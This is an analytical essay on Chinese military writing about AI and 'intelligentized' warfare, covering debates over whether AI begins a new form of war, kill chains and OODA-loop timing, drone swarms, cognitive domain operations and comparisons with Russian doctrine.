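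Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng forecast three phases of intelligentized warfare in a 2021 book that Puranen and Kukkola summarize. In the "germinating phase", which peaks by 2030, AI handles routine work such as analyzing intelligence. In the "developed phase", around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms increasingly fight without a human in the loop. In the "mature phase", which has no stated date, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any intellectual task, takes charge of whole formations and designs operations. AI has since advanced faster than this schedule assumed. By Li Dapeng's reasoning, that strengthens the case for a break with earlier warfare, although faster progress in software alone has not reorganized any army.

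### Informatized war with intelligent units

Two civilian scholars of international relations, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), make the most detailed case against the claim that AI creates a new form of war in *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance*. Jia taught at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang at Peking University. They complain that other authors describe AI inaccurately, generalize from a few striking cases and mix present facts with science fiction.

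One of the works Jia and Wang criticize is a 2016 newspaper article by Yuan Yi, apparently the same Yuan Yi who helped write the three-part test. The article appeared shortly after AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go. Yuan took the victory as evidence that computers could imitate intuition and inspiration, and suggested that AI might transform command and push informatized war toward an intelligentized form. Jia and Wang reply that a single sensational success cannot support that conclusion. Most decisions in war lack the fixed rules and clear winner of a game of Go.

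They describe AI as a tool that finds statistical correlations in data. In their view, it works well on tasks with clear limits and rules and easily measured results. They then examine how such a tool would affect an informatized force, first its individual units, then the structure that connects them, and finally the process of fighting.

Individual units become more capable and cheaper. In a US Navy exercise in October 2017, an MQ-9 drone relayed signals from sonar buoys to a ground station. An algorithm planned a search for a submarine, and the station sent the plan back to the drone. Training a fighter pilot takes about five years and costs between $3 million and $11 million, while a trained program can be copied into every aircraft. Jia and Wang consider the time more important than the money, because an air force cannot train new pilots during a short war.

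The structure of military forces changes because many cheap units can replace a few valuable ones. Mechanized armies were organized like a tree, with a command center at the trunk. Informatized forces form a network, but some points matter much more than others. An aircraft carrier, for example, is a sensor and communications base, a headquarters and a source of firepower, so losing one can cripple the forces around it. The enemy has no such target in a swarm where many drones can do the same job.

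Jia and Wang support the value of numbers with Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat named after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. Suppose that forces A and B can all fire at each other, and that each unit destroys enemies at a fixed rate, *a* for A's units and *b* for B's. Their losses over time are then:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, so a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, not exponentially as Jia and Wang say. If 200 drones fight 100 equally good ones to the end, the larger side keeps about 173, the square root of 200² − 100². The law also assumes that every drone can find and reach a target, which a real enemy would try to prevent.

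Fighting speeds up because AI shortens the OODA loop. Jia and Wang point to the modern fighter jet, whose sensors deliver information faster than its pilot can make decisions. They believe AI could assist with those decisions or take the lead in making them.

Despite these changes, Jia and Wang conclude that AI is an "enabler" (赋能器) of informatized war and does not begin a new generation of warfare. It improves existing sensors, networks and weapons. Drones may free a small force from depending on a few key points, but a great power's whole military still needs its command centers, bases, airfields and radar stations. AI also cannot directly affect strategic decisions, since problems between great powers often cannot be turned into games with clear rules. Jia and Wang therefore expect "informatized war based on intelligent units", and they use this conclusion in a separate argument about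 deterrence.

They borrow the idea of "redomaining" from the economist Brian Arthur. Redomaining means achieving an old purpose with a different family of technologies, which also opens up new possibilities. The move from mechanized to informatized war was a redomaining because computers and networks did work that engines could not. In their view, the move to AI is not another redomaining, since AI is a branch of information technology.

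That classification is weak support for Jia and Wang's conclusion, because a computer is a kind of machine, yet they accept that computers began a new form of war. Their expectation that AI would remain specialized is also dated, since general-purpose models now write software, analyze documents and draft plans across many subjects. The point about bases and airfields holds up better, because better software does not make a runway harder to hit.

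Jia and Wang's three levels correspond closely to the three parts of the 2019 test: units to weapons, structure to organization, and process to ways of fighting. They find change at all three levels, at least among small forces in combat. They reject the idea of a new form of war mainly because the changes do not reach the military as a whole, but the 2019 test does not specify whether they must.

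### Designing the next war, and Douhet's mistake

Some of the 2023 PLA Daily articles that Takagi read argue more ambitiously for a break with earlier warfare. One argument is that leading armies design wars. This gives the "war design" of Wang Ke and colleagues a competitive purpose, because an army that designs the next form of war would make its rivals follow. Wang Ke and colleagues quote Mao Zedong's 1938 warning that an army which fails to predict war can only follow it and be tied down by it.

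This argument is awkward for a Marxist. Puranen and Kukkola explain that Chinese theory treats the form of war as a material condition to which armies must adapt. If the form depends on material conditions, an army can anticipate it and perhaps hasten it, but cannot design it freely.

Takagi also reports the argument that a new technology can make an old problem disappear without anyone solving it. Nineteenth-century cities never found a good way to remove the manure of thousands of horses, but the problem went away when cars replaced the horses. By the same reasoning, some of an army's present weaknesses may stop mattering in the next form of war.

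This would naturally appeal to a military that is behind its main rival. China might never need to match the United States in aircraft carriers, for example, if swarms of cheap drones made carriers too vulnerable to use. Puranen and Kukkola found that many Chinese scholars expect an early lead in intelligentization to let China "leap" ahead, even if only a small share of its forces made the change. But the horse manure story is convincing because we already know that cars replaced horses. A city that stopped cleaning its streets in 1890 because it expected a new vehicle would have had dirty streets for many years.

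Takagi objects that an earlier theory of revolutionary technology failed. Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers would decide future wars. He expected that defenders would not be able to stop them, that bombing cities would break civilian morale, and that the public would force its government to make peace. Armies and navies would only have to hold their positions in the meantime.

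In the Second World War, fighters guided by radar shot down many bombers. Bombing German cities killed hundreds of thousands of people but did not cause the collapse Douhet expected, and Allied armies still had to conquer Germany. Japan did surrender without an invasion, but after atomic bombs, a naval blockade and a Soviet attack, none of which was part of Douhet's theory.

Douhet correctly predicted that aircraft would change war, but he was wrong about how they would win it. His mistake shows that evidence of AI's importance in war is not evidence for a particular theory of how it will win. It does not prove that Chinese theorists are wrong about AI, since many other predictions about new weapons came true. Aircraft also became central to war without removing the need for the older services, which is closer to the view of AI as an advanced stage of informatized war.

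Hu Jian, who worked on PLA exercises for many years, wrote that some theories taken from foreign wars became distorted on the training ground. In brigade exercises, the attacking "red" side could not find a weak point in the "blue" defense. Blue officers told Hu that they could still win even if red captured their brigade command post, because battalions and smaller units did most of the fighting and could coordinate among themselves. Striking key points to paralyze an enemy, a central idea of informatized war, did not work against a small, tightly knit force.

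### What the theorists expect to stay the same

Several PLA Daily essays discuss what changes in intelligentized war and what stays the same. Yang Wenzhe published one in 2019. In 2020, Fu Wanjuan, Yang and Xu Chunlei wrote about what stays the same, and Xu, Yang and Hu Jianwen wrote a companion article about what changes, which Iida cites. The essays argue that war still serves politics, that people still decide it and that uncertainty remains.

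The idea that war serves politics comes from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who called war the continuation of policy by other means. Lenin and Mao both adopted it. The idea limits the winning mechanism, because an algorithm can find a target but cannot show that destroying it will serve the war's aim.

The claim that war always has a political purpose is nearly true by definition. Clausewitz's followers would hardly call organized violence "war" without one, so no change in technology could refute the claim. The claim is more useful as a warning to officers who might judge a campaign by the number of targets destroyed.

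The essays also cast doubt on Puranen and Kukkola's conclusion that Chinese scholars see AI as transforming the form of warfare and "perhaps even the nature of war itself". Some may hold that view, but Yang and coauthors argued the opposite in the PLA's main newspaper.

Old principles of fighting can also survive in a new form. *Actively Promoting Innovation in Military Theory in the Digital-Intelligence Age*, a PLA Daily article of October 27, 2026, accepts the value of traditional maxims such as concentrating superior forces and attacking where the enemy is unprepared, though it calls them naturally vague. Experienced commanders could fill the gaps by intuition, but software needs definitions and numbers. Someone would have to turn "concentrate superior forces" into something like a required ratio of drones to targets, in a given area and by a given time, before the battle begins.

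### Are people still decisive?

Mao wrote in 1938, when China was fighting a better-equipped Japan, that weapons are an important factor in war but people are the decisive one. The PLA has repeated the principle ever since, and most authors on intelligentized war keep it.

Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces argues that people decide battles because only people are capable of purposeful action of their own. In Iida's account, Wang adds that big data, deep learning and advanced chips are products of human wisdom. That shows that people created the machines, but not that people decide a battle once the machines are running. For example, the engineers who design a missile's guidance system are indispensable, but they don't choose its target.

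Jia Yushu, another Chinese author, attacked the slogan itself, which is unusual because the principle comes from Mao. The criticism has force because "people are decisive" is ambiguous. It can mean that people build the weapons, that they set the aims of the war, that their courage and skill determine who wins, or that they make the decisions in combat. AI hardly affects the first two claims but could considerably weaken the others, and authors who repeat the slogan without choosing a meaning avoid the difficult part of the question. The slogan also leaves open who should hold the authority to command.

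Zhang Guangshan and Meng keep the principle but modify it. They write that the art of command will no longer depend on the sudden insight of a few military geniuses, because any commander will be able to consult stored experience through AI models. Human judgment would still matter, but much of it would come from people who were absent or long dead. A mediocre commander could benefit from a great one's decisions, as long as the old situation really resembles the new one.

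"People's war" (人民战争) is Mao's doctrine that a weaker army can survive and win by mobilizing the population, which supplies recruits, food and information and wears down an invader over a long struggle. It is about the relationship between an army and the public, so it differs from the similar-sounding principle about people and weapons, which concerns the relative importance of soldiers and equipment.

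Xi kept people's war in official policy in his report to the 2022 Party congress. In one sentence, he called for studying the features of informatized and intelligentized war and for developing the strategy and tactics of people's war. He did not explain how the two fit together. One plausible answer is that the PLA would now mobilize engineers, factories and data instead of peasants with rifles. Hsieh expected the PLA to strengthen "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology and resources between the armed forces and the civilian economy.

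Some predictions give the public little part in future wars. Jia and Wang quote Feng Shuai, a Chinese scholar of international relations, who wrote in 2018 that intelligent weapons would leave all fighting to machines and reduce casualties to nearly zero. They reply that this may come true in the long run but has no factual basis at present. The prediction also contradicts the spirit of people's war, in which a country's willingness to endure losses is one of its main strengths.

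### How the fog of war changes

Chinese authors disagree about how AI will affect the uncertainty of war, which Clausewitz compared to fog. In a 2019 article, Yang Yaohui, one of the optimists, described a network connecting every soldier, weapon and sensor, which would check reports against one another and discard false ones. Yang wrote that the flow of information had "almost" lifted the fog, and that machines would help commanders get as close as possible to the truth of the battlefield. Yet the same article described AI as primitive, because computers could then simulate 25,000 of the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain.

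Liu Shucai argued in 2018 that the fog of war would change rather than disappear, and Zeng and Li made a similar argument in 2024. Zhang Guangshan and Meng describe the change as a shift from too little information to too much. Commanders used to piece together a picture from fragments, and now their main task is to remove the noise.

An excess of information can be as confusing as a shortage. Suppose sensors detect 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are missile launchers, and software classifies each vehicle correctly 95 percent of the time. The software will flag about 48 of the launchers, but also about 498 ordinary vehicles. Only about one in eleven of the flagged vehicles is a launcher, so the commander still does not know where the launchers are, even though the sensors have detected every vehicle.

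Better sensors may also leave the future as uncertain as before. A May 18 essay in PLA Daily (2021) claimed that intelligent reconnaissance could reveal the battlefield in precise detail, but warned that the course of a battle would become harder and harder to predict because the situation would change too fast. Zhang Guangshan and Meng likewise promise commanders a continuously updated "battlefield movie", but also write that uncertainty will increase markedly.

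The two claims are compatible if the movie covers the present and the uncertainty is about what happens next. Both sides react to what they see, so faster information produces more reactions in the same time. *Actively Promoting Innovation in Military Theory* adds another reason for uncertainty when it describes modern war as a vast complex system with "emergence", meaning that the parts together behave in ways that none of them does alone. A commander with many autonomous machines may therefore be unsure how their own side will behave, as well as the enemy.

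Of the constants of war in the essays by Yang and coauthors, the persistence of uncertainty has the best support. Even authors who are enthusiastic about AI give reasons for it, and it does not depend on a definition or a slogan. It also weakens the claim that better data and algorithms will reliably produce victory.

### A comparison with Russian thinking

Puranen and Kukkola explain that Russian theorists, following Clausewitz, also distinguish war's permanent "nature", which is armed struggle for political ends, from its changing "character", which depends largely on technology and society. The constants in the PLA Daily essays resemble the Russian "nature" of war, and the Chinese "form of war" resembles its "character". Russian terminology is more varied and contested, while in China the leadership settles the official terms.

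Puranen and Kukkola collected texts from January 2014 to October 2024 and grouped the references to AI by theme. They derived six "core assumptions" about AI from the Chinese debate and seven from the Russian one. Writers in both countries expect a revolutionary increase in military power and a large role for autonomous weapons, and fear falling behind the United States.

Russian military authors generally expect AI to change war less than Chinese authors do. They mostly fit it into existing ideas, such as automated command systems and information superiority, and Puranen and Kukkola judge that Russian thinking "still exists within the paradigm of informatisation". Some include AI as a factor in calculations of the balance of forces and estimate that it could make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. Russian authors usually want AI to support commanders and do not endorse merging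 human and machine decision-making, which many Chinese authors expect.

Chinese and Russian authors differ most clearly on organization. Chinese authors predict that large, expensive platforms will give way to shifting combinations of people and small machines, and that traditional unit structures will change too. Russian authors hardly discuss what AI will do to military organization. They describe changes in weapons and in some ways of fighting, but not the change in organization that the three-part test of 2019 requires for a new form of war.

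Puranen and Kukkola write that the invasion of Ukraine has, at least for now, turned Russian attention back to winning conventional wars. Many Russian authors have not dismissed AI, though, and see the war as a demonstration of what it could do. Puranen and Kukkola also suggest other explanations for the difference between Russia and China, including the influence of Cold War ideas in Russia and China's position as a rising power looking for a way to overtake the leader.

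The contrast between Chinese and Russian writing is probably less sharp than it appears, because a method that looks for shared assumptions tends to leave out the people who disagree. Puranen and Kukkola cite a 2020 work by Jia and Wang on the low cost of autonomous weapons, but do not mention that Jia and Wang deny that AI starts a new form of war. Jia and Wang's view of AI as an "enabler" would fit comfortably into the Russian debate.

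### The line in PLA Daily in late 2026

Recent PLA Daily articles describe a transition to intelligentized war but do not call it complete. *Military Rules Come Before Algorithms* describes intelligentized war as showing its first signs. *Grasping the Timing and Momentum of Military Intelligentization*, from October 24, quotes a rule from Engels and presents AI as the current example of it.

Jia and Wang quote the same sentence from Engels and conclude that war with AI is still informatized war. The quotation fits both views because Engels wrote about changes in how armies fight but did not say how large a change must be to begin a new historical stage. Its use in PLA Daily shows that the newspaper wants officers to regard the change as unavoidable, but it is weak evidence that the leadership has decided whether AI begins a new stage of war.

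The October 27 article begins by stating that war is undergoing a deep shift from an informatized to an intelligentized form. It later uses a joint term, "informatized and intelligentized war" (信息化智能化战争), which also appears in Xi's 2022 report. The joint term lets an author prepare officers for the new form without announcing that the old one is over. Zhang Xicheng stresses urgency more, arguing that forms of war never evolve at an even pace and that a single force can suddenly push them forward. Zhang names intelligentization as that force today.

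*Actively Promoting Innovation in Military Theory* also proposes a faster way to produce theory. Armies used to draw lessons from a war only after it ended, which the article considers too slow when each new war may require its own theory. It recommends recording every engagement as data, replaying it in simulation with different assumptions, and simulating possible future wars to study how to win them. Simulation would let the PLA test ideas without fighting, which is valuable for a force with little recent combat experience. But the results depend on the assumptions of the people who build the simulation. One that used Douhet's estimates of civilian morale, for example, would have wrongly shown that bombing would win the war.

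## How AI is expected to speed up attacks, run unmanned forces and influence minds

When PLA Daily's theorists write about using AI in battle, they most often discuss how commanders make decisions. Of the 132 articles on AI in Takagi's 2023 sample of about 370, 40 concerned decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 cognitive domain operations and 10 situational awareness. Cognitive domain operations aim to change what enemy leaders, troops or publics perceive, believe and decide. Situational awareness means knowing where both sides are and what they are doing. At least 41 articles dealt with something else, such as training, supply or AI in general.

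Wang and colleagues consider existing AI well suited to the first half of the OODA loop, observing and orienting, which includes finding and classifying possible targets. They judged in late 2025 that deciding and acting might require "robust world models" (reliable internal models of physics, cause and effect, and risk), which AI lacked. AI has improved quickly since then, so this judgment may already be out of date for routine plans. PLA Daily probably emphasizes decisions because many of its readers are officers who want to know how AI will affect their own work.

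### One strike from detection to damage assessment

*Watching New Trends in Precision Fire Strikes*, a 2021 PLA Daily article by Hao Fei, Shao Huiwen and Wang Lili, divides a precision strike into four steps: finding and identifying the target, tracking it, striking it and assessing the result. Suppose the PLA wants to strike an enemy destroyer that is sailing among 19 merchant ships 600 kilometers off the coast and keeps its radar off most of the time.

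Satellites, drones and coastal radars first have to find the ships in a large area of sea. Wang and colleagues found Chinese research on detecting small objects, recognizing radar jamming and classifying what an enemy radar is doing. If the destroyer briefly turns on its radar, for instance, software might determine from the signal whether the radar is scanning the horizon or tracking one of the drones.

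AI then has to work out which of the 20 ships is the destroyer. Chinese authors hope to do this by combining information from land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the radio spectrum, which separate intelligence systems often handle in isolation. For example, if one ship's radar reflection is ten times as likely to come from a destroyer as from a merchant ship, the probability that it is the destroyer rises from 5 percent to 34 percent. An equally informative radio intercept raises it to 84 percent, and an equally informative satellite image raises it to 98 percent. The calculation assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent, which would not be true if an enemy had fitted a merchant ship with several kinds of false signal.

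Hao and coauthors give the example of Osama bin Laden, whom they say the American military found in 2011 through big-data analysis. But American intelligence officers found his house mainly by identifying and following a courier, so the case is weak evidence for the power of algorithms.

Once software has picked out the destroyer, drones have to follow it as it changes course. Chinese engineers have published methods for tracking ships and for tracking targets with drones. If the destroyer launches its own drones, the PLA also needs to know what they are for. Four researchers at the Air Force Engineering University worked on predicting the intent of unmanned systems, which could help the PLA tell a reconnaissance drone from an attack drone or a decoy. A force that cannot tell the difference may waste expensive missiles on decoys.

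The next step is to choose a weapon. In PLA Daily in January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, described a method called "order dispatch" (订单派单). Chinese ride-hailing services use similar words for matching a passenger with a driver. Headquarters would publish a list of targets and update it in real time, instead of assigning targets to particular aircraft or missile units in advance. Software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do and assign the task. For the destroyer, it might choose a coastal missile battery over a nearby aircraft with small bombs. Gao and Chen describe the system as "autonomously closing the kill chain", while Hao and coauthors insist that people must decide whether, when and how to strike.

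During the missile's flight, AI could plan its path and guide it in the last few kilometers. Hao and coauthors expect future missiles to recognize targets, avoid threats and coordinate with one another. They also want the option of controlling a missile after launch or letting it work alone. This would help against the destroyer, which could be many kilometers from its last known position when the missile arrived.

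Finally, the PLA has to find out whether the strike worked. Smoke on a drone's camera does not show whether the destroyer can still fire. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that describes a method for assigning ground-attack drones according to damage assessments. Applied to ships, a similar method would send another missile if the destroyer still seemed able to fight, and otherwise free the remaining weapons for other targets.

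### From a kill chain to a kill web

Hao and coauthors want to replace the kill chain, which fails if any step fails, with a "kill web" (杀伤网), in which many sensors, command systems and weapons can take over from one another. If a strike has five steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole strike succeeds only 59 percent of the time. With two independent ways of completing each step, the chance of success would rise to 95 percent. The gain would be smaller if both ways relied on the same satellite or radio link.

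The web would also shift some decisions from headquarters to the machines. Each missile or drone would run its own small OODA loop, while a larger loop would pass through many machines across the battlefield. If the enemy shot down the drone following the destroyer, another could take over without waiting for headquarters to change the plan.

All of this depends on moving data quickly. Zhou Xiaoli of the National University of Defense Technology calls the battlefield information network "the foundation for constructing the kill chain". According to Wang and colleagues, most public discussion in the PLA does not address what happens if the network is inadequate. The problem gets more attention in the engineering journals, which have published papers on increasing bandwidth, reducing delays, detecting interference and keeping units working when communications fail.

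The amount of data can be a problem even without enemy jamming. If 200 drones each sent video at five megabits per second, the network would have to carry a gigabit per second. The traffic would be a tiny fraction of that if each drone analyzed its own video and sent only the type and position of every ship. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether greater autonomy will reduce the need for constant transmission. But a headquarters that receives only a label cannot check the drone's judgment against the video.

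### The figures for the shrinking OODA loop

*Beware of New Challenges in Intelligentized Operations*, a PLA Daily essay by Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu (2021), gives the time forces took to complete the OODA loop as about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that both found and attacked targets worked "almost in real time". Li and coauthors conclude that war is gradually entering an "instant-kill" era.

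They cite no source for the series, but some of the figures resemble ones in American publications from the early 2000s. *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) and *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), both in Air & Space Forces Magazine, discuss the US Air Force's efforts to strike faster. The military news site StrategyPage (2003) describes the delays in 1991. *Increasing Reliance on Space Systems in Combat*, a chapter of a US Air Force history, cites averages given by Lieutenant General Brian Arnold, who ran the center that bought the Air Force's space systems.

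| War | PLA Daily's figure | Figures in American publications |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days | A day or several days to get an attack assigned to most newly found targets (StrategyPage); about a day on average to identify and hit a target (Arnold) |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours | 14 days on average to approve a fixed target (Air & Space Forces Magazine) |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | 19 minutes | 19 minutes for one strike by a B-52 bomber (Air & Space Forces Magazine); about 45 minutes on average (Arnold) |
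| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | A goal of under 10 minutes for mobile targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine); about 11 minutes on average (Arnold) |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time | No comparable figure |

The 19 minutes almost certainly come from the B-52 strike, a single favorable case that the PLA Daily series presents as the speed of a whole war. An American controller on the ground could see Taliban troops and tanks massed on a ridge, measured their position with a laser and had permission to call in attacks on such targets. A bomber was already overhead. Air & Space Forces Magazine chose the strike as an example of unusually quick targeting and added that most targeting took "much longer than 19 minutes".

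The 10 minutes for Iraq may be Arnold's average, rounded, or the goal that General John Jumper, the Air Force's chief of staff, had set before the invasion. The figure for 1991 is plausible if it includes planning, since American air staffs then usually planned each day's strikes two or three days ahead. The three hours PLA Daily gives for Kosovo are harder to explain, because more than a dozen governments voted on targets there and approval of a fixed target took over 100 times as long. A pilot who came across a tank might have attacked much sooner, but that would be a different measurement.

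Unlike the earlier figures, which are for wars, the last figure is for a type of weapon. A drone that carries both a camera and a missile can attack almost as soon as its operator decides to, because it does not have to wait for another aircraft. The United States already had such drones in Afghanistan. By March 2003, its operators could match a Predator drone's pictures with coordinates in less than a minute and fire a missile in near real time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The contrast between 10 minutes in 2003 and almost none in 2020 therefore mostly reflects the choice of example.

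Arnold's averages still fell from about a day to 11 minutes in 12 years, so the trend was real. But calling it a shorter OODA loop overstates it, because the American figures mostly measure the time between identifying a target and hitting it. They leave out unsuccessful searches and the time a headquarters needs to understand an enemy's plan or decide whether a target is worth attacking. In 1991, for example, American pilots tried to destroy Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but the Iraqis usually fired and drove away before the aircraft could find them.

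The series also does not show the effect of AI. The improvements before 2003 came largely from better communications, satellite-guided bombs and armed drones, which in Chinese terms were informatization. Major General Daniel Leaf of the US Air Force gave an example from two training flights. In one, British pilots who received directions by voice took about 10 minutes to see their target. In the other, pilots of American F-16s with a simple data link found and attacked a similar target in less than a minute.

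Leaf also noted that no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain if the aircraft is 20 minutes away. In the destroyer example, a cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second would need 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometers. If AI shortened the decision from 10 minutes to one, the total would fall from 50 minutes to 41, a saving of 18 percent. A hypersonic missile flying at 1.5 kilometers per second would take about seven minutes, so the same nine-minute saving would cut the total by more than half. An army with slow missiles therefore has much less to gain from quick decisions, which helps to explain why Hao and coauthors want hypersonic weapons as well as AI.

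Li Shihua and coauthors present the series more as a warning than as a promise. They expect that opportunities to attack will disappear quickly and that commanders will face incomplete intelligence and unclear rules of engagement. In another article on the same newspaper page, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao recommend that troops gather for an attack and then scatter before the enemy can complete an OODA loop. An enemy who hides well can also make a fast kill chain useless by leaving it without targets. Lu and Liu claim that Yugoslav forces kept more than 80 percent of their fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing in 1999 by hiding in mountains and forests.

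Claims about speed have since become more ambitious. *The "Instant-Kill Era" Calls Even More for "Slow Skills"*, a PLA Daily article of November 19, 2026, compares the effect of faster loops to the contraction of length in Einstein's theory of relativity. It expects a shift from wars of attrition, in which an army gives up territory to gain time, to sudden, simultaneous attacks on the whole depth of an enemy's forces. An army that fails to act in the first few hours of such a war might not be able to gain time by giving up territory.

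Chinese writers have found a more relevant example in the 2026 American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which used AI. Liu (2026) reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that a PLA Daily commentary called the campaign the first to integrate AI into the entire cycle of operations and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

### Swarms and group intelligence

A swarm is a group of unmanned machines that coordinate with one another, so a person can direct the group without steering each machine. Chinese authors expect this coordination to produce what they call "group intelligence" or "collective intelligence". Takagi found a comparison of swarms to flocks of birds and colonies of bees in PLA Daily. A bird in a flock mainly responds to its neighbors, matching their direction and staying close without crowding them, so the flock can turn together without a leader.

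Zhang Guangshan and Meng similarly expect their army-wide network to understand more than any of its members could alone. Simple rules can keep drones in formation, but judging an enemy's plan is much harder, and the comparison with birds does not show that a swarm could do it. Members of a group can also all make the same mistake, as when drones running the same software misread the same decoy.

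The engineering papers deal with narrower problems. Wang and colleagues found studies on planning paths, keeping formation and dividing up tasks. Some use "event-triggered" control, which suits a swarm with little bandwidth because a drone updates its commands or contacts its neighbors only when something has changed enough to matter.

Dividing up tasks is harder than sending each drone to the nearest target. Suppose drone A is two minutes from a radar and three minutes from a launcher, while drone B is three minutes from the radar and nine from the launcher. If A goes to the radar, B needs nine minutes to reach the launcher. If A goes to the launcher and B to the radar, both targets come under attack within three minutes. A computer can solve much larger versions of this problem quickly when it has complete and current information. In combat, targets move, drones crash and some messages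 never arrive, so the machines have to keep revising the assignments, sometimes with conflicting information.

Chinese authors hope to use such groups for saturation attacks, which send more weapons at once than a defense can stop. If a ship can shoot down 20 drones in the time available and 60 attack, 40 get through. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District describes cheap drones, vehicles and underwater craft that would combine by themselves and slip through enemy defenses. Some of the PLA Daily articles that Takagi read describe groups of underwater machines that would take control of the deep sea and attack ships from below. Their authors hope this would let a weaker navy challenge a stronger one.

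Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned systems to eventually be as numerous as crewed ones. They also expect swarms to become the "main actors" in war as the machines become more autonomous. Chai Shan, a military author, argued in September 2025 that air warfare will "ultimately and inevitably" become intelligentized. The Washington Times (2026) calls his article an "internal" military report, although it appeared in the PLA's newspaper. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center that translated the article, described it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The article is therefore a good guide to acceptable opinion in the PLA, but it does not commit the PLA's air force to any purchases.

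Cost is a large part of the case for unmanned forces. Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong (2021), in *The Contest of Spear and Shield*, a PLA Daily article, compare an American Predator drone at about $3 million with an F-22 fighter at about $123 million. The two are not substitutes, because a Predator cannot fight other aircraft for control of the sky. Yang and Gao also claim that stopping drones costs far more than using them. That is often true when a defender fires an expensive missile at a cheap drone. It is less convincing for jamming, lasers and microwave weapons, which they also list as defenses and which cost little per use.

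Despite their enthusiasm, Yang and Gao expect mixed crewed and unmanned forces to remain the most effective for a long time. People would control the pace of the fighting, while machines would reduce casualties. They cite Israel's 1982 attack on Syrian air defenses in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israeli drones tricked the Syrians into switching on their radars, and missiles fired from the ground and air then homed in on the signals. The drones were essential, but they would have achieved little without the aircraft, missiles and earlier reconnaissance.

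Swarms also have weaknesses. Yang and Gao recommend attacking the ships or aircraft that launch the drones and the communication links that hold a swarm together. They mention reports that Iran captured an American stealth drone in 2011 by deceiving it electronically. A swarm without a central command post may survive the loss of a headquarters but still need satellite navigation, fuel and a launch site.

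Other authors doubt that high technology will dominate every war. Takagi found that some PLA Daily writers expected irregular warfare with simple weapons to continue alongside high-tech fighting and therefore called for close coordination between crewed and unmanned forces. The war in Ukraine gives this view some support. Wang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that people still controlled most of the drones there by hand and that the drones did not coordinate with one another. Ukraine and Russia have shown that large numbers of drones can change a war without forming swarms as Chinese engineers use the term.

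### Cognitive domain operations

Chinese writers treat the human mind as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and they expect AI to make influence campaigns more precise. In the PLA Daily articles that Takagi summarizes, software would analyze large amounts of online data to identify what different groups believe and fear, then help produce messages for each group and assess how people responded. The articles compare this to how companies use browsing and shopping records to target advertisements. They also discuss disinformation, deepfakes and the use of large language models to analyze public opinion.

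The comparison with advertising is limited because a military can't measure its results as easily as a company can count purchases that follow an advertisement. It may see people share messages meant to weaken a country's will to fight without knowing whether anyone has changed their mind. Software can easily end up maximizing views because it can measure them, even though they aren't the purpose of the campaign.

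Some Chinese authors rank controlling the enemy's mind above destroying its forces. They reason that the purpose of war is to make an enemy accept a political demand. Missiles and troops do this indirectly, by making resistance painful or impossible. If one side could change its opponent's decision directly, it would not need to destroy the opponent's forces. Li Shihua and coauthors write that the idea of victory is expanding beyond killing troops and taking territory to include "soft penetration" that affects morale and disrupts command.

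Takagi's earlier essay, *New Tech, New Concepts*, calls direct control of the enemy's will the core of intelligentized warfare. It suggests that this approach would appeal to Beijing because an invasion of Taiwan would be difficult and costly. China has limited landing forces, its landing craft are vulnerable to missiles, and a surprise attack on American forces could bring the United States fully into the war. This reasoning is not evidence that Chinese leaders have chosen the approach.

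Takagi's main example comes from a book by Pang Hongliang, a Chinese strategist who began writing about intelligentized warfare in 2004. Pang imagines tiny robots, perhaps disguised as small animals, that enter the rooms of a president, legislators or military commanders and threaten them until they give in. Because the public might react angrily, an influence campaign would prepare people to accept the change of policy. The scenario relies partly on forms of mind control that do not exist. It also assumes that a government would keep a promise made under threat even once its leaders were safe.

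Takagi says that Pang's scenario is not an official plan, but also claims that Xi has officially adopted the theory Pang developed. The evidence is the 2019 defense white paper, which said only that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon and did not endorse Pang's idea of controlling leaders' minds. Takagi's later count also weakens the claim that such control is the core of the concept. Only 14 of the 132 PLA Daily articles on AI in 2023 concerned cognitive operations, while nearly three times as many were about decision-making.

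*Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of AI in Future Wars* (Syzov, 2026) describes two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading defense journal. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in August 2026 that cognitive warfare would form the core of advanced combat capability, in contrast to the traditional physical domain.

Zhu uses "cognitive" to cover more than propaganda. The general wants the PLA to use AI to get ahead of its opponents in situational awareness and command decisions as well as psychological warfare. In this sense, software that finds an enemy ship sooner is part of cognitive warfare even if it influences nobody. Li Shihua and coauthors also use "cognitive confrontation" broadly, to include contests between people and machines and between AI systems.

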